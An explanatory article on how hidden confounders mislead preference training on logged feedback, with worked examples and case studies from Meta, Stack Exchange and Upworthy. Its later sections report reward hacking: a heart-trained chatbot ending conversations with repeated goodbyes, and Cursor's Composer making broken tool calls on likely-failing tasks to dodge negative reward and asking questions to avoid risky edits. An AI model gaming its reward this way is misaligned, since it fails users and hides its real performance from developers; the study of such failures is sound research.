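# Unobserved confounding in offline preference optimization and logged human feedback

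## How models learn from logged approval, and how a hidden common cause misleads them

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that people approve of what it writes. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of fine-tuning on example answers. It uses data on human reactions, such as a paid rater picking the better of two answers, a user tapping a thumbs-up, or forum members voting one reply above another. Much of this data is logged feedback, which consists of records of prompts, responses and people's reactions that were collected before training began and did not come from the model being trained. Training only on such a fixed set of responses is called offline training.

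A log records what happened after certain responses were sent, but a developer wants to know what would happen if the model wrote in a certain way from now on. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title may have drawn more bookings in the past, but cheap homes book well under any title, and a model that learned from those records could put "affordable" on a luxury riverside property. Price is a confounder here because it influenced both the wording and the bookings, and it is an unobserved confounder if the records leave it out. The word "affordable" is then a spurious correlate of approval, meaning that it is associated with more bookings in the data but adding it to a title would not increase them.

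### From preference pairs to a trained model

The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a response y_w that someone preferred and a response y_l that they liked less. To turn pairs into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference between their rewards:

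P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The model is a simplification because no single score per response can reproduce that pattern.

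In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. Its loss is the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the stored pairs, which shrinks as the network scores preferred answers further above rejected ones. They then train the language model π to write responses that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference model π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

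maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)), with y sampled from π

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model producing responses that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The language model samples its own responses during this phase, so the training is on-policy even if the reward model was trained entirely on old data.

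The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two responses, this shifts the log-odds between them by the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A low β can therefore turn a modest difference in measured approval into a large change in behaviour, whether or not the responses caused that difference.

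Nobody can sum over every possible response to find the constant Z(x) that makes those probabilities add up to one, so the formula is hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel, and what is left is a loss on the language model itself:

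L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on the stored pairs. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, because the ratio of the language model's probabilities to the reference model's serves as the reward. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

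Neither loss includes the propensity, which is the probability that the logging policy (the model, person or mixture of the two that chose the logged responses) would give a certain kind of response in a given context. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count it as an advantage that DPO does not depend on how the samples were produced, since it can then learn from another model's responses. This is convenient, but it also means that DPO makes no correction when something influenced both the logging policy's choice of responses and the ratings.

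### Seeing a response and setting it

Confounding has an exact definition, which compares two quantities. P(approval | response) is the share of approval among the occasions on which the response in fact occurred. P(approval | do(response)) is the share that would follow if someone stepped in and gave that response on every occasion, regardless of what normally leads to it. Confounding is the gap that common causes open between them. If u stands for a hidden variable, the two differ only in their weights:

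P(approval | response) = Σ_u P(approval | response, u) · P(u | response)

P(approval | do(response)) = Σ_u P(approval | response, u) · P(u)

The upper line weights each kind of user by how often it appeared with the response, while the lower line weights it by how common it is overall. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write the Bradley–Terry probability in its do() form and show that ordinary DPO, which ignores u, fits the conditional form in the upper line instead.

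Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, make the same distinction between the average reaction of the people who happened to read a text and the average reaction if the whole population read it. They argue that training should aim for the population average. They give the example of a developer who wants a model to unlearn hate speech. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so some hateful posts look like good examples when the ratings come from self-selected readers.

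A log can stand in for an experiment if three conditions hold. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies these conditions, which come from causal inference, to preference data. Consistency means that the recorded reaction is the one the response would have drawn if someone had assigned it. No unobserved confounders means that, among occasions with the same recorded context, the choice of response was unrelated to how people were disposed to react. Overlap, or positivity, means that every kind of response had some chance of appearing in every relevant context.

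For text, overlap makes sense only for kinds of response, because an exact answer of several hundred words almost never recurs. Lin and colleagues expect the condition to cause little trouble, since developers often fine-tune a model on text from the relevant domain first. This seems reasonable for whole genres but optimistic for a specific trait that appeared in nearly all or almost none of the logging policy's responses.

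Analysts can look for failures of overlap by counting, but counting does not reveal a hidden confounder, and neither does collecting more of the same data. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to recover each language model's causal value when users choose which model to use, under assumptions that include stateless, single-round use. A small experiment that assigns models at random supplies unbiased ratings, and rerunning the models on stored prompts supplies the responses to score. The large usage log only reduces statistical error. The paper concludes that without the randomized experiment, no amount of logged data identifies the causal values.

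### Three ways of logging approval

How far a log departs from these conditions depends heavily on who or what produced the responses and on what the person reacting to them could see.

The simplest logs pair each response with a user's reaction. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons among the most common techniques for collecting feedback on models in public use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) labelled each chatbot response by whether the user had given it a heart. Because the user sees only one response per turn, comparing responses also means comparing different turns, and usually different people.

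It is less obvious how a user's hidden mood could have influenced the response, given that a language model has only its input and some random sampling to go on. Jin and Syrgkanis make this point into a formal assumption: once the context and the choice of model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no further effect on the text. Where the record keeps the whole input and training makes full use of it, the assumption is reasonable for a single exchange. It breaks down in several ordinary situations:

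- The user picks the model. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its answers generously.
- The conversation has many rounds. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude repeated and adaptive interactions from their result, because there the user's state generally does affect the output beyond what the recorded context captures.
- The record keeps only part of the input. Earlier turns, hidden instructions or signals from the app may have shaped the response and then dropped out of the training data.

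The developer's own software can also introduce confounding. Frauen and colleagues describe a router that sends hard questions to a larger model. The larger model may then look worse in the logged averages only because it received harder questions.

Human-written answers ranked by votes are a more doubtful source. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) consists of Reddit posts with their comments and vote counts. *VPO* (2024), a paper on using those counts, shows how the standard conversion turns a ranked list of comments into pairs, in which each comment beats the one below it and every win carries the same margin. The expertise, timing and community of the person who chose to write each answer affected both the text and its reception. Loghmani notes that answers posted earlier may collect more views and therefore more votes. In the causal diagram that Le and colleagues draw for SHP,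 the community influences the prompt, both responses and the votes. On a forum for academics, for example, people are more likely to write formal answers and also to upvote them. Vote counts also fit the consistency assumption less well, since an answer's total depends partly on which other answers appeared next to it.

Most of these routes for confounding are absent when one rater compares two samples from a model. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the same model writes both responses to a prompt, and a person picks one. Lambert gives several examples of the interface, including an early one from Anthropic and a ChatGPT screen that offered the user two completions side by side. With some interfaces, raters grade their preference on a five- or eight-step scale, though developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

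This design is strong because, given the prompt, only the model's random draws decide which responses appear. The rater's haste, expertise or good mood cannot affect a response's length or politeness, so the mix of raters is the same for each kind of response, and P(u | response, x) equals P(u | x). The two formulas above then agree within each prompt. Pairing also helps. If a generous rater adds the same amount to every score, that amount cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, just as Z(x) did. Lin and colleagues argue similarly that crowdsourced ratings of single texts are in effect a randomized experiment when the platform assigns texts to readers at random.

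Some confounding remains even when responses are sampled at random, because sampling randomizes whole responses and leaves their features bundled together. If a model's more thorough answers also tend to be longer and have more headings, a reward model can attribute to the headings approval that raters gave for thoroughness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of such quirks in preference models, found that the models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and that miscalibration rates for vague and jargon-heavy responses exceeded 50%. Some of that may come from raters who actually like structure, which is a different problem, but the study's remedy targets the bundling by adding pairs in which a response altered to show the feature is labelled the loser.

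Prompts are the other source of confounding that randomization leaves in place. Responses are randomized only within a prompt, but people usually write their own prompts, and the aims that lead someone to ask a question also affect how they judge the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a separate form of confounding. It matters when a reward model trained on one group's questions is applied to another's.

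### A worked example: the assistant that says goodbye

To illustrate the size of the error, suppose an assistant's training record keeps only the user's last message. In 20% of the turns where that message is just "thanks", the user is about to leave. The assistant that produced the log could see the whole conversation and could often tell when a user was about to leave, so it said goodbye in 80% of those turns and in 5% of the other "thanks" turns.

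Leaving users give a heart 30% of the time whatever the assistant writes. Staying users give one 2% of the time after a goodbye, which is no use to them, and 10% of the time after any other reply. So a goodbye never earns a heart here. It makes no difference to people who are leaving and puts off those who are not. (Han and colleagues saw a real model at Meta overproduce goodbyes when they trained it too hard on hearts.)

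In 10,000 such turns, the expected counts are these:

| User | Reply | Turns | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Goodbye | 1,600 | 480 |
| Leaving | Other | 400 | 120 |
| Staying | Goodbye | 400 | 8 |
| Staying | Other | 7,600 | 760 |

The record has no column for the user's plans. Across both kinds of user, goodbyes received 488 hearts in 2,000 turns (24.4%) and other replies received 880 in 8,000 (11.0%), so goodbyes look more than twice as good.

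The causal rates use the same four heart rates but weight them by each group's share of the population. Leaving users received 80% of the logged goodbyes but make up only 20% of the population. If the assistant said goodbye to everyone, hearts would come at a rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. If it never did, the rate would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14.0%, so never saying goodbye earns more hearts, the reverse of the ranking in the logs.

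DPO needs pairs, so suppose the developer builds them from the log of single responses. They draw one turn with a goodbye and, independently, one turn with another reply, and keep the pair only if exactly one of the two got a heart. The pairs look valid because every recorded prompt is the same "thanks". The goodbye wins when it has the heart and the other reply does not, which happens with probability 0.244 × 0.890 = 0.217. It loses with probability 0.110 × 0.756 = 0.083. The odds are therefore 2.61 to 1, and goodbyes win 72% of the kept pairs. With random assignment, the two probabilities would be 0.076 × 0.860 = 0.065 and 0.140 × 0.924 = 0.129, and goodbyes would win 34%.

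The Bradley–Terry reward gap in favour of goodbyes is the logarithm of those odds. It is 0.96 when estimated from the log and −0.68 under random assignment. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model says goodbye 20% of the time, so its odds of saying goodbye are 0.25. The optimal policy for the logged gap multiplies these odds by exp(0.96/0.5), about 6.8, which gives odds of 1.70 and a goodbye rate of 63%. With the causal gap of −0.68, the factor is about 0.26 and the goodbye rate is 6%.

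| | From the log | Under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts after a goodbye | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Hearts after another reply | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Decided pairs that the goodbye wins | 72% | 34% |
| Goodbye rate at the DPO optimum | 63% | 6% |

The trained model can use only the word "thanks", so it says goodbye both to users who are leaving and to users who are staying. A developer who trusted the logged rates would expect it to collect hearts in 19.4% of turns, but it would collect them in only 10.0%. The assistant that produced the log did better, at 13.7%, because it said most of its goodbyes to people who did not mind them.

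An analyst can't detect the mistake from the log, because a world with no leaving users could produce the same log. In that world, a goodbye would simply please people 24.4% of the time and other replies would please them 11.0% of the time, and 63% would be the right answer. The effect is unidentifiable, meaning that two incompatible accounts fit the data equally well. We know the truth here only because the example is invented. With a real log, an analyst who suspects a hidden variable can only ask how strongly it would have to influence the responses before the 72% became meaningless.

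Either of two changes to the data collection would have prevented the error. First, if the log had recorded which users were leaving, training could have treated the two groups separately. Among leaving users, goodbyes and other replies would then tie, so the goodbye rate would stay at the reference model's 20%. Among staying users, goodbyes would win only 16% of decided pairs, which pushes the optimal goodbye rate below 1%. Second, the assistant could have shown each user one reply of each kind. If users reacted to each reply as they do in the log, goodbyes would win 32% of decided pairs, which is close to the 34% above and correctly below one half.

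### Confounding and three problems that resemble it

Frauen and colleagues list several reasons why logged data can mislead: a past policy chose the actions, only some outcomes have labels, and the human or model judges make systematic errors. Sparse data is another reason. Distinguishing these problems matters because they need different fixes.

Confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor affects both which response a user sees and how the user reacts to it. Assigning responses at random removes it. Selective feedback occurs when only some users react, so the rated responses differ from the unrated ones even if responses were assigned at random. Measurement bias is a gap between what people approve of and what is correct or good for them, and it would remain even if every user rated every response. Poor coverage means that some kinds of response rarely occurred in some contexts, so the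 model has to extrapolate there even if users rate honestly.

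## Heart reactions at Meta: a chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta trained versions of its public assistant, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions, and those versions started saying goodbye too often. This case is harder to diagnose than the invented goodbye example because Meta's training data included far more of each conversation and the company tested the trained versions on live users. Han and colleagues, who ran the project, call the method reinforcement learning from user feedback.

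### From hearts to a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to react with a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, most often in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated with retention (whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting). A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The regression controlled for several covariates, including how many prompts the user sent that day, but it is also observational, so someone who already enjoys chatbots may give hearts and come back for the same reason.

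The team then assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the user's latest prompt, the assistant's response and a label for whether it got a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team oversampled the examples with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of message, so the predicted probabilities are too high but the ranking of responses stays the same. Oversampling neither adds nor removes confounding. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label and used its prediction, which they call P[Love], as the reward.

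On later conversations, the reward model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. The messages compared came from different conversations, so a model could do well by detecting that a chat was friendly and winding down, without evaluating the response. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a reaction late in a conversation may reflect the user's own prompts or the assistant's earlier responses.

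They tested whether a reward model could learn to rank pairs of responses from single labelled ones. From a public Anthropic dataset of paired ratings, they kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it by whether raters had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at ranking than one trained on the full pairs. But random selection made every prompt equally likely to contribute a good response or a bad one, so the test did not reproduce the problem in Meta's logs, where the prompt alone could predict the label.

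Each run trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update used the selected one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Training ran for about 10,000 steps. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety on separate prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

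### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] on fixed prompts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
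| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline was roughly 1,000 hearts per million messages, so the moderate version gained about 97 extra hearts per million and the aggressive version about 280. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, but Meta randomized users, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. With corrected intervals, the aggressive version's gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but the moderate version's might not be.

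Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but the gaps between scores can be converted into preference rates. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to one of its answers about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

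The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Responses stayed about the same length. Both heart-trained versions also ended responses with about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" In one example, a user greets the assistant after some earlier turns. The baseline asks how the user is and offers to help, while the moderate version replies "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wishes the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes answered one gibberish message after another with "Bye!" and a promise to be there in the future. The team classifies this as reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

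### Why goodbyes scored well

Han and colleagues' explanation is that users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

This looks like confounding by the user's wish to leave, as in the invented example. That wish would prompt both the goodbye and the heart, even if no goodbye had ever caused a heart.

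This reading is doubtful because the record was fairly complete. The reward model received the latest prompt and up to ten turns of history, which in most conversations must have been nearly all of the assistant's own input. A user's wish to leave could influence the assistant's reply, and so act as a confounder, only if the user expressed it, and an expressed wish was usually in the data. The confounder was therefore mostly observed, by the strict definition. A perfect learner with unlimited data would have compared goodbyes with other replies to the same kind of message, and would have credited goodbyes only with their own effect on heart reactions.

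The actual reward model probably had too few examples. If the logged responses contained "bye" about as often as the baseline's did, the million examples included some 7,000 to 8,000 goodbyes, about 1,400 of them with hearts. Most of the goodbyes presumably followed a sign-off, and very few can have answered a greeting or gibberish. In those contexts the reward model had to extrapolate, and it could easily have overvalued goodbyes because they had done well elsewhere. The most likely explanation therefore combines two problems that are easily confused. A common cause produced the association, and the shortage of examples in some contexts kept the reward model from adjusting for that cause. This fits the team's observation that the repeated goodbyes were most common after unclear prompts, where the context gave the reward model little information.

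Training on-policy, with the model's own samples, did not help because a classifier fitted to old logs judged the four candidate responses to each prompt. If one of them ended in a farewell, the classifier could score it higher because farewells had received hearts in other conversations. New user reactions could not correct these scores. If users had judged the four responses themselves, the comparison would have been a small randomized experiment.

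### How much of the gain was real

Much of what the reward model P[Love] learned evidently did cause hearts. If it had learned only spurious correlates, training on it would not have been expected to raise hearts among randomly assigned users, as it did in the live test. A backtest on ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts also supports this. Han and colleagues used P[Love] to score each model's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that live tests had measured.

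The reward model may have somewhat overpredicted the live gains. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while the live gains were 9.7% and 28%. Training that exploited errors in the reward model would produce such a gap, but so could chance, since both predictions lie inside the confidence intervals for the live gains. The backtest also provides little evidence about goodbyes in particular, because it used models that Meta had not trained on hearts, and these had no special reason to overuse goodbyes.

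The word "bye" could account for only a small part of the 28% gain in hearts. Suppose the doubling is entirely causal, so that adding "bye" to an average message doubles its chance of a heart. The aggressive version used the word in about 2.1% more of its messages than the baseline did, which would raise total hearts by about 2% and leave the other 26 points unexplained. The gain is thus compatible with goodbyes either pleasing people or having no effect. But counting "bye" is a narrow measure of goodbyes. The "nice chatting with you" reply does not contain the word, and the halving of follow-up questions suggests a much broader habit of closing conversations.

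That habit could have raised the measured rate even if nobody liked it, because Meta counted hearts per message. If a user always leaves one heart at the end of a chat, the rate is 10% when the chat has ten responses and 20% when the assistant cuts it to five. If the number of hearts per conversation stayed the same, shortening conversations by 22% would produce the entire 28% gain.

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, analyses this kind of problem in general. When a company swaps one model for another, the change in an average metric is the sum of two effects:

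change in metric = performance effect + composition effect

The performance effect is the difference between the models' scores on the same prompts. The composition effect arises because the new model changes which prompts people send, and some prompts score better than others. A live test measures only the sum of the two effects. In Li's example, one email-writing model does at least as well as another on every type of task, yet has a lower overall success rate, 81% against 87%, because its excellent first drafts encourage users to give it harder tasks. Conversely, a chatbot that steers people toward a cheerful ending could score higher without giving better replies, because people would send it messages that tend to score well. Counting hearts per user rather than per message would remove the distortion from shorter chats. Li also recommends reporting results separately for each important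 class of prompt.

### A test that could separate tone from goodbyes

Meta randomized whole models, which differed in tone, farewells and follow-up questions, so the live test can measure only the combined effect of these changes. Comparing the aggressive version's messages with and without "bye" would reintroduce the original confounding, because the word was not randomly assigned to messages.

A factorial experiment, which randomizes each feature separately, would do better. In each conversation, the system would pick one turn at random and prepare four versions of the assistant's reply that have the same content but differ in tone (cheerful or neutral) and in whether they include a farewell. It would send one of the four at random and record whether the user had already said goodbye. It would do this only once per conversation, because a farewell affects everything that comes after it.

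If goodbyes merely accompany the end of a chat, adding one after a sign-off should not change the number of hearts, and adding one elsewhere should leave it unchanged or lower it. If people reward a friendly farewell, the number should rise. The experimenters could also use the same messages to estimate the effect of tone, and could track hearts per user over the following week and whether the user carried on with the task.

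Meta would have enough traffic to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level would take about 24,000 messages with a farewell and 24,000 without. Looking only at users who have not signed off would take the same number of messages from them. Detecting a 10% relative change would take about 1.6 million messages in each group, more than each arm of Meta's test was guaranteed to have.

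The developer can run an easier check without users by adding a farewell to stored responses and measuring how much P[Love] rises, separately for conversations that are ending and conversations that are not. This could have exposed the problem before training, but it doesn't show whether users agree with the reward model's scores.

### Other attempts to train on production feedback

Another Meta team found the same pattern in a different product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, which the team called "ending bias". Users also tended to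 react to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict thumbs favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.

Nie and colleagues also found that the share of positive reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifiers could score well by recognizing the use. The classifiers also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, which the team calls "confounding context". The team concluded that such models were unsuitable for direct optimization in online reinforcement learning. They kept only the thumbs-up and continuation predictors, as extra scores for selecting training examples, and relied mainly on annotators who compared alternative responses to the same conversation.

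Their work suggests a second explanation for the endless goodbyes. In one experiment, they hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the language model copying the style of earlier turns. A chatbot that has said "Bye!" once may repeat it partly for the same reason, regardless of how the reward model scores farewells.

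Training on hearts led to fewer follow-up questions, whereas choosing responses that users were likely to answer led to more requests for information. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million logged responses from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, to train classifiers that picked the best of 20 candidate responses. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, the share of responses seeking information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%, and the share judged controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%. A classifier that predicted a joyful reply of at least five words halved the controversial share from 17% to 8.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial remarks may provoke users into replying once more, though they did not test the new models in live conversations.

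Most of these systems learned from a stored batch of reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the coding tool Cursor instead updates its Composer model as often as every five hours, using reactions to the version in use at the time. Fresh reactions would help with the thin coverage in Meta's case, because once a chatbot starts saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, the next batch of data includes those goodbyes and the lack of hearts after them. Fresh reactions would not remove confounding by themselves, because the model still determines which users get which response.

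They also don't stop a model from exploiting gaps in the feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls (commands to read a file or run a program, for example), and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and they changed the reward.

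## Stack Exchange votes and news headlines: logged outcomes checked against experiments

Meta's live test didn't randomize goodbyes, so it doesn't establish their effect. Loghmani studied logged approval in three settings where the correct answer is known independently of the log. On a forum, a planted phrase has no effect on votes by construction. For news headlines, randomized tests provide the correct ranking. In a simulation, the equations determine the correct answer.

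### A greeting that no voter saw

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained preference models on ranked pairs from Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (a network of sites where users vote on answers to questions) before fine-tuning them on other tasks. They also tried replacing each losing text with one written by a model. This improved results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but they suspected this was because all its wrong answers are machine-written. The preference model may have learned partly to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

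Loghmani adapted their approach to the Academia Stack Exchange, where answers posted on Mondays get more votes. After the votes had been cast, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, so the greeting can't have caused any of the votes. The study kept 33,194 short answers to questions with several answers, of which 4,937 (14.9%) were posted on a Monday.

SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, was then trained in two rounds. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate answers to 5,000 of the questions. DPO then trained it on 11,886 pairs of answers to other questions, treating the higher-voted answer in each pair as the preferred one. On 3,000 held-out questions, the word "Happy" appeared in 1.1% of the original model's outputs, 13.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 21.2% after DPO.

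Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use votes. It minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over the example answers, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data. A question gives almost no clue about which weekday someone will answer it, so the model achieves the lowest loss by opening with the greeting about 15% of the time.

DPO responds to how often the greeting wins. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 51.9%. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is only ln(958/887), or 0.077. But the DPO optimum divides the gap by β, which was 0.1 here, so the odds of the greeting should rise by a factor of exp(0.77), or about 2.2. That would raise the greeting's rate from 13.7% to 25.5%. The observed rate was 21.2%, a 1.7-fold rise in the odds, so the log-odds rose by about 70% of the predicted amount. With β at 0.5, the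 same win rate would have raised the greeting's rate only to 15.6%.

This is confounding only if Monday's advantage is real. If the weekday made no difference, an imbalance as large as 958 to 887 would still occur about one time in ten, and more often after allowing for the many pairs that share a question. Loghmani repeated the training with five random seeds and sampled outputs five times from each model, which guards against luck in training. But all of these runs used the same pairs, and DPO amplifies a chance imbalance just as much as a real one. Putting the greeting on a random seventh of the answers instead, and repeating this with many different draws, would show how much of the rise comes from chance.

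The planted greeting is also much easier to learn than any natural trace of the weekday in people's writing. It appears in the same place in every Monday answer and never in the others, whereas natural traces must be faint. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can teach a model to use a clean marker noticeably often when answers containing it win 52% of the time, but not that models trained on the original answers learn anything about Mondays.

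More plausible confounders on such a forum come from the author. Both answers in a pair reply to the same question, so they share the question's popularity, but their writers' reputations can differ. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) estimated from Stack Exchange logs that gold badges shown beside an author's name raise the votes on an answer, and that this effect is 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as an ordinary regression suggests. If people with gold badges also use more links and bold type, a model can learn those habits as signs of a badge. One of Loghmani's DPO-trained models answered a question about emailing professors with "Happy Monday!", bold phrases and repeated links to an encyclopedia article on reciprocity. Loghmani suggests the model had associated such features with good answers. We can't tell from votes alone whether the links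 earned approval or merely came from writers who would have been popular anyway.

### Upworthy's headline tests, cut down to a log

The headline study avoids planted text. Upworthy was an American publisher that tried out several "packages", each a headline with an image, for every article. Its website assigned each visitor's browser session to one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. According to Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, the archive holds 32,487 of these tests, which ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. (Loghmani dates the site's traffic to 2023, ten years too late.)

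Only comparisons within a test are causal. Upworthy's audience grew and changed quickly. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a study of the same archive, reports that it had reached 80 million unique viewers in November 2013. Staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of the participants in any test then running. A headline's click rate therefore depends partly on when it ran. Writers' styles and subjects also changed over time, so the date can affect both a headline's wording and its clicks.

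Loghmani kept the 17,682 tests in which only the headline varied and paired headlines from the same test whenever their click rates differed significantly at the 5% level. The training portion had 24,842 pairs, covering 27,745 packages. To imitate a log, Loghmani kept one random package and its click rate from each training test and discarded the others. This left 7,285 packages, or 26%.

Both versions used the same kind of reward model. A Pythia language model processed the story's opening, the posting date and the headline, and a small trained layer converted its internal representation into a score. Loghmani trained this layer to predict which of two headlines won when using the experimental data, and to predict click rates when using the imitation log. Both versions were tested on 8,387 held-out pairs from randomized tests, using AUC, which measures ranking accuracy and is 0.5 for guessing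 and 1 for a perfect ranking. With the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the AUC was 0.82 after training on the experimental data and 0.74 after training on the imitation log.

So most of the useful signal survived, but the missing 0.08 has several possible causes:

- The imitation log had about a quarter as many packages.
- It contained no direct comparisons. A model that sees one headline per story has to work out how much of the click rate belongs to the story, which is difficult even without confounding.
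- Dates and subjects could mislead the model by influencing both wording and clicks.

This analysis can't separate the effect of losing the randomized comparisons from the effect of having less data. A better control would also cut the experimental data to 7,285 packages, while keeping rival headlines together. Since less data rarely improves accuracy, the 0.08 is best treated as a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost without the randomized comparisons in this dataset, not as an estimate of confounding.

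It is also not an upper limit for logs in general, because this log has unusually little confounding. Loghmani picked the surviving headline from each test at random, whereas in a real log an editor would have chosen it. Upworthy's editors usually published the winning package but sometimes overruled the result. If an editor saved the cleverest headlines for the most promising stories, that would create confounding that the imitation log leaves out.

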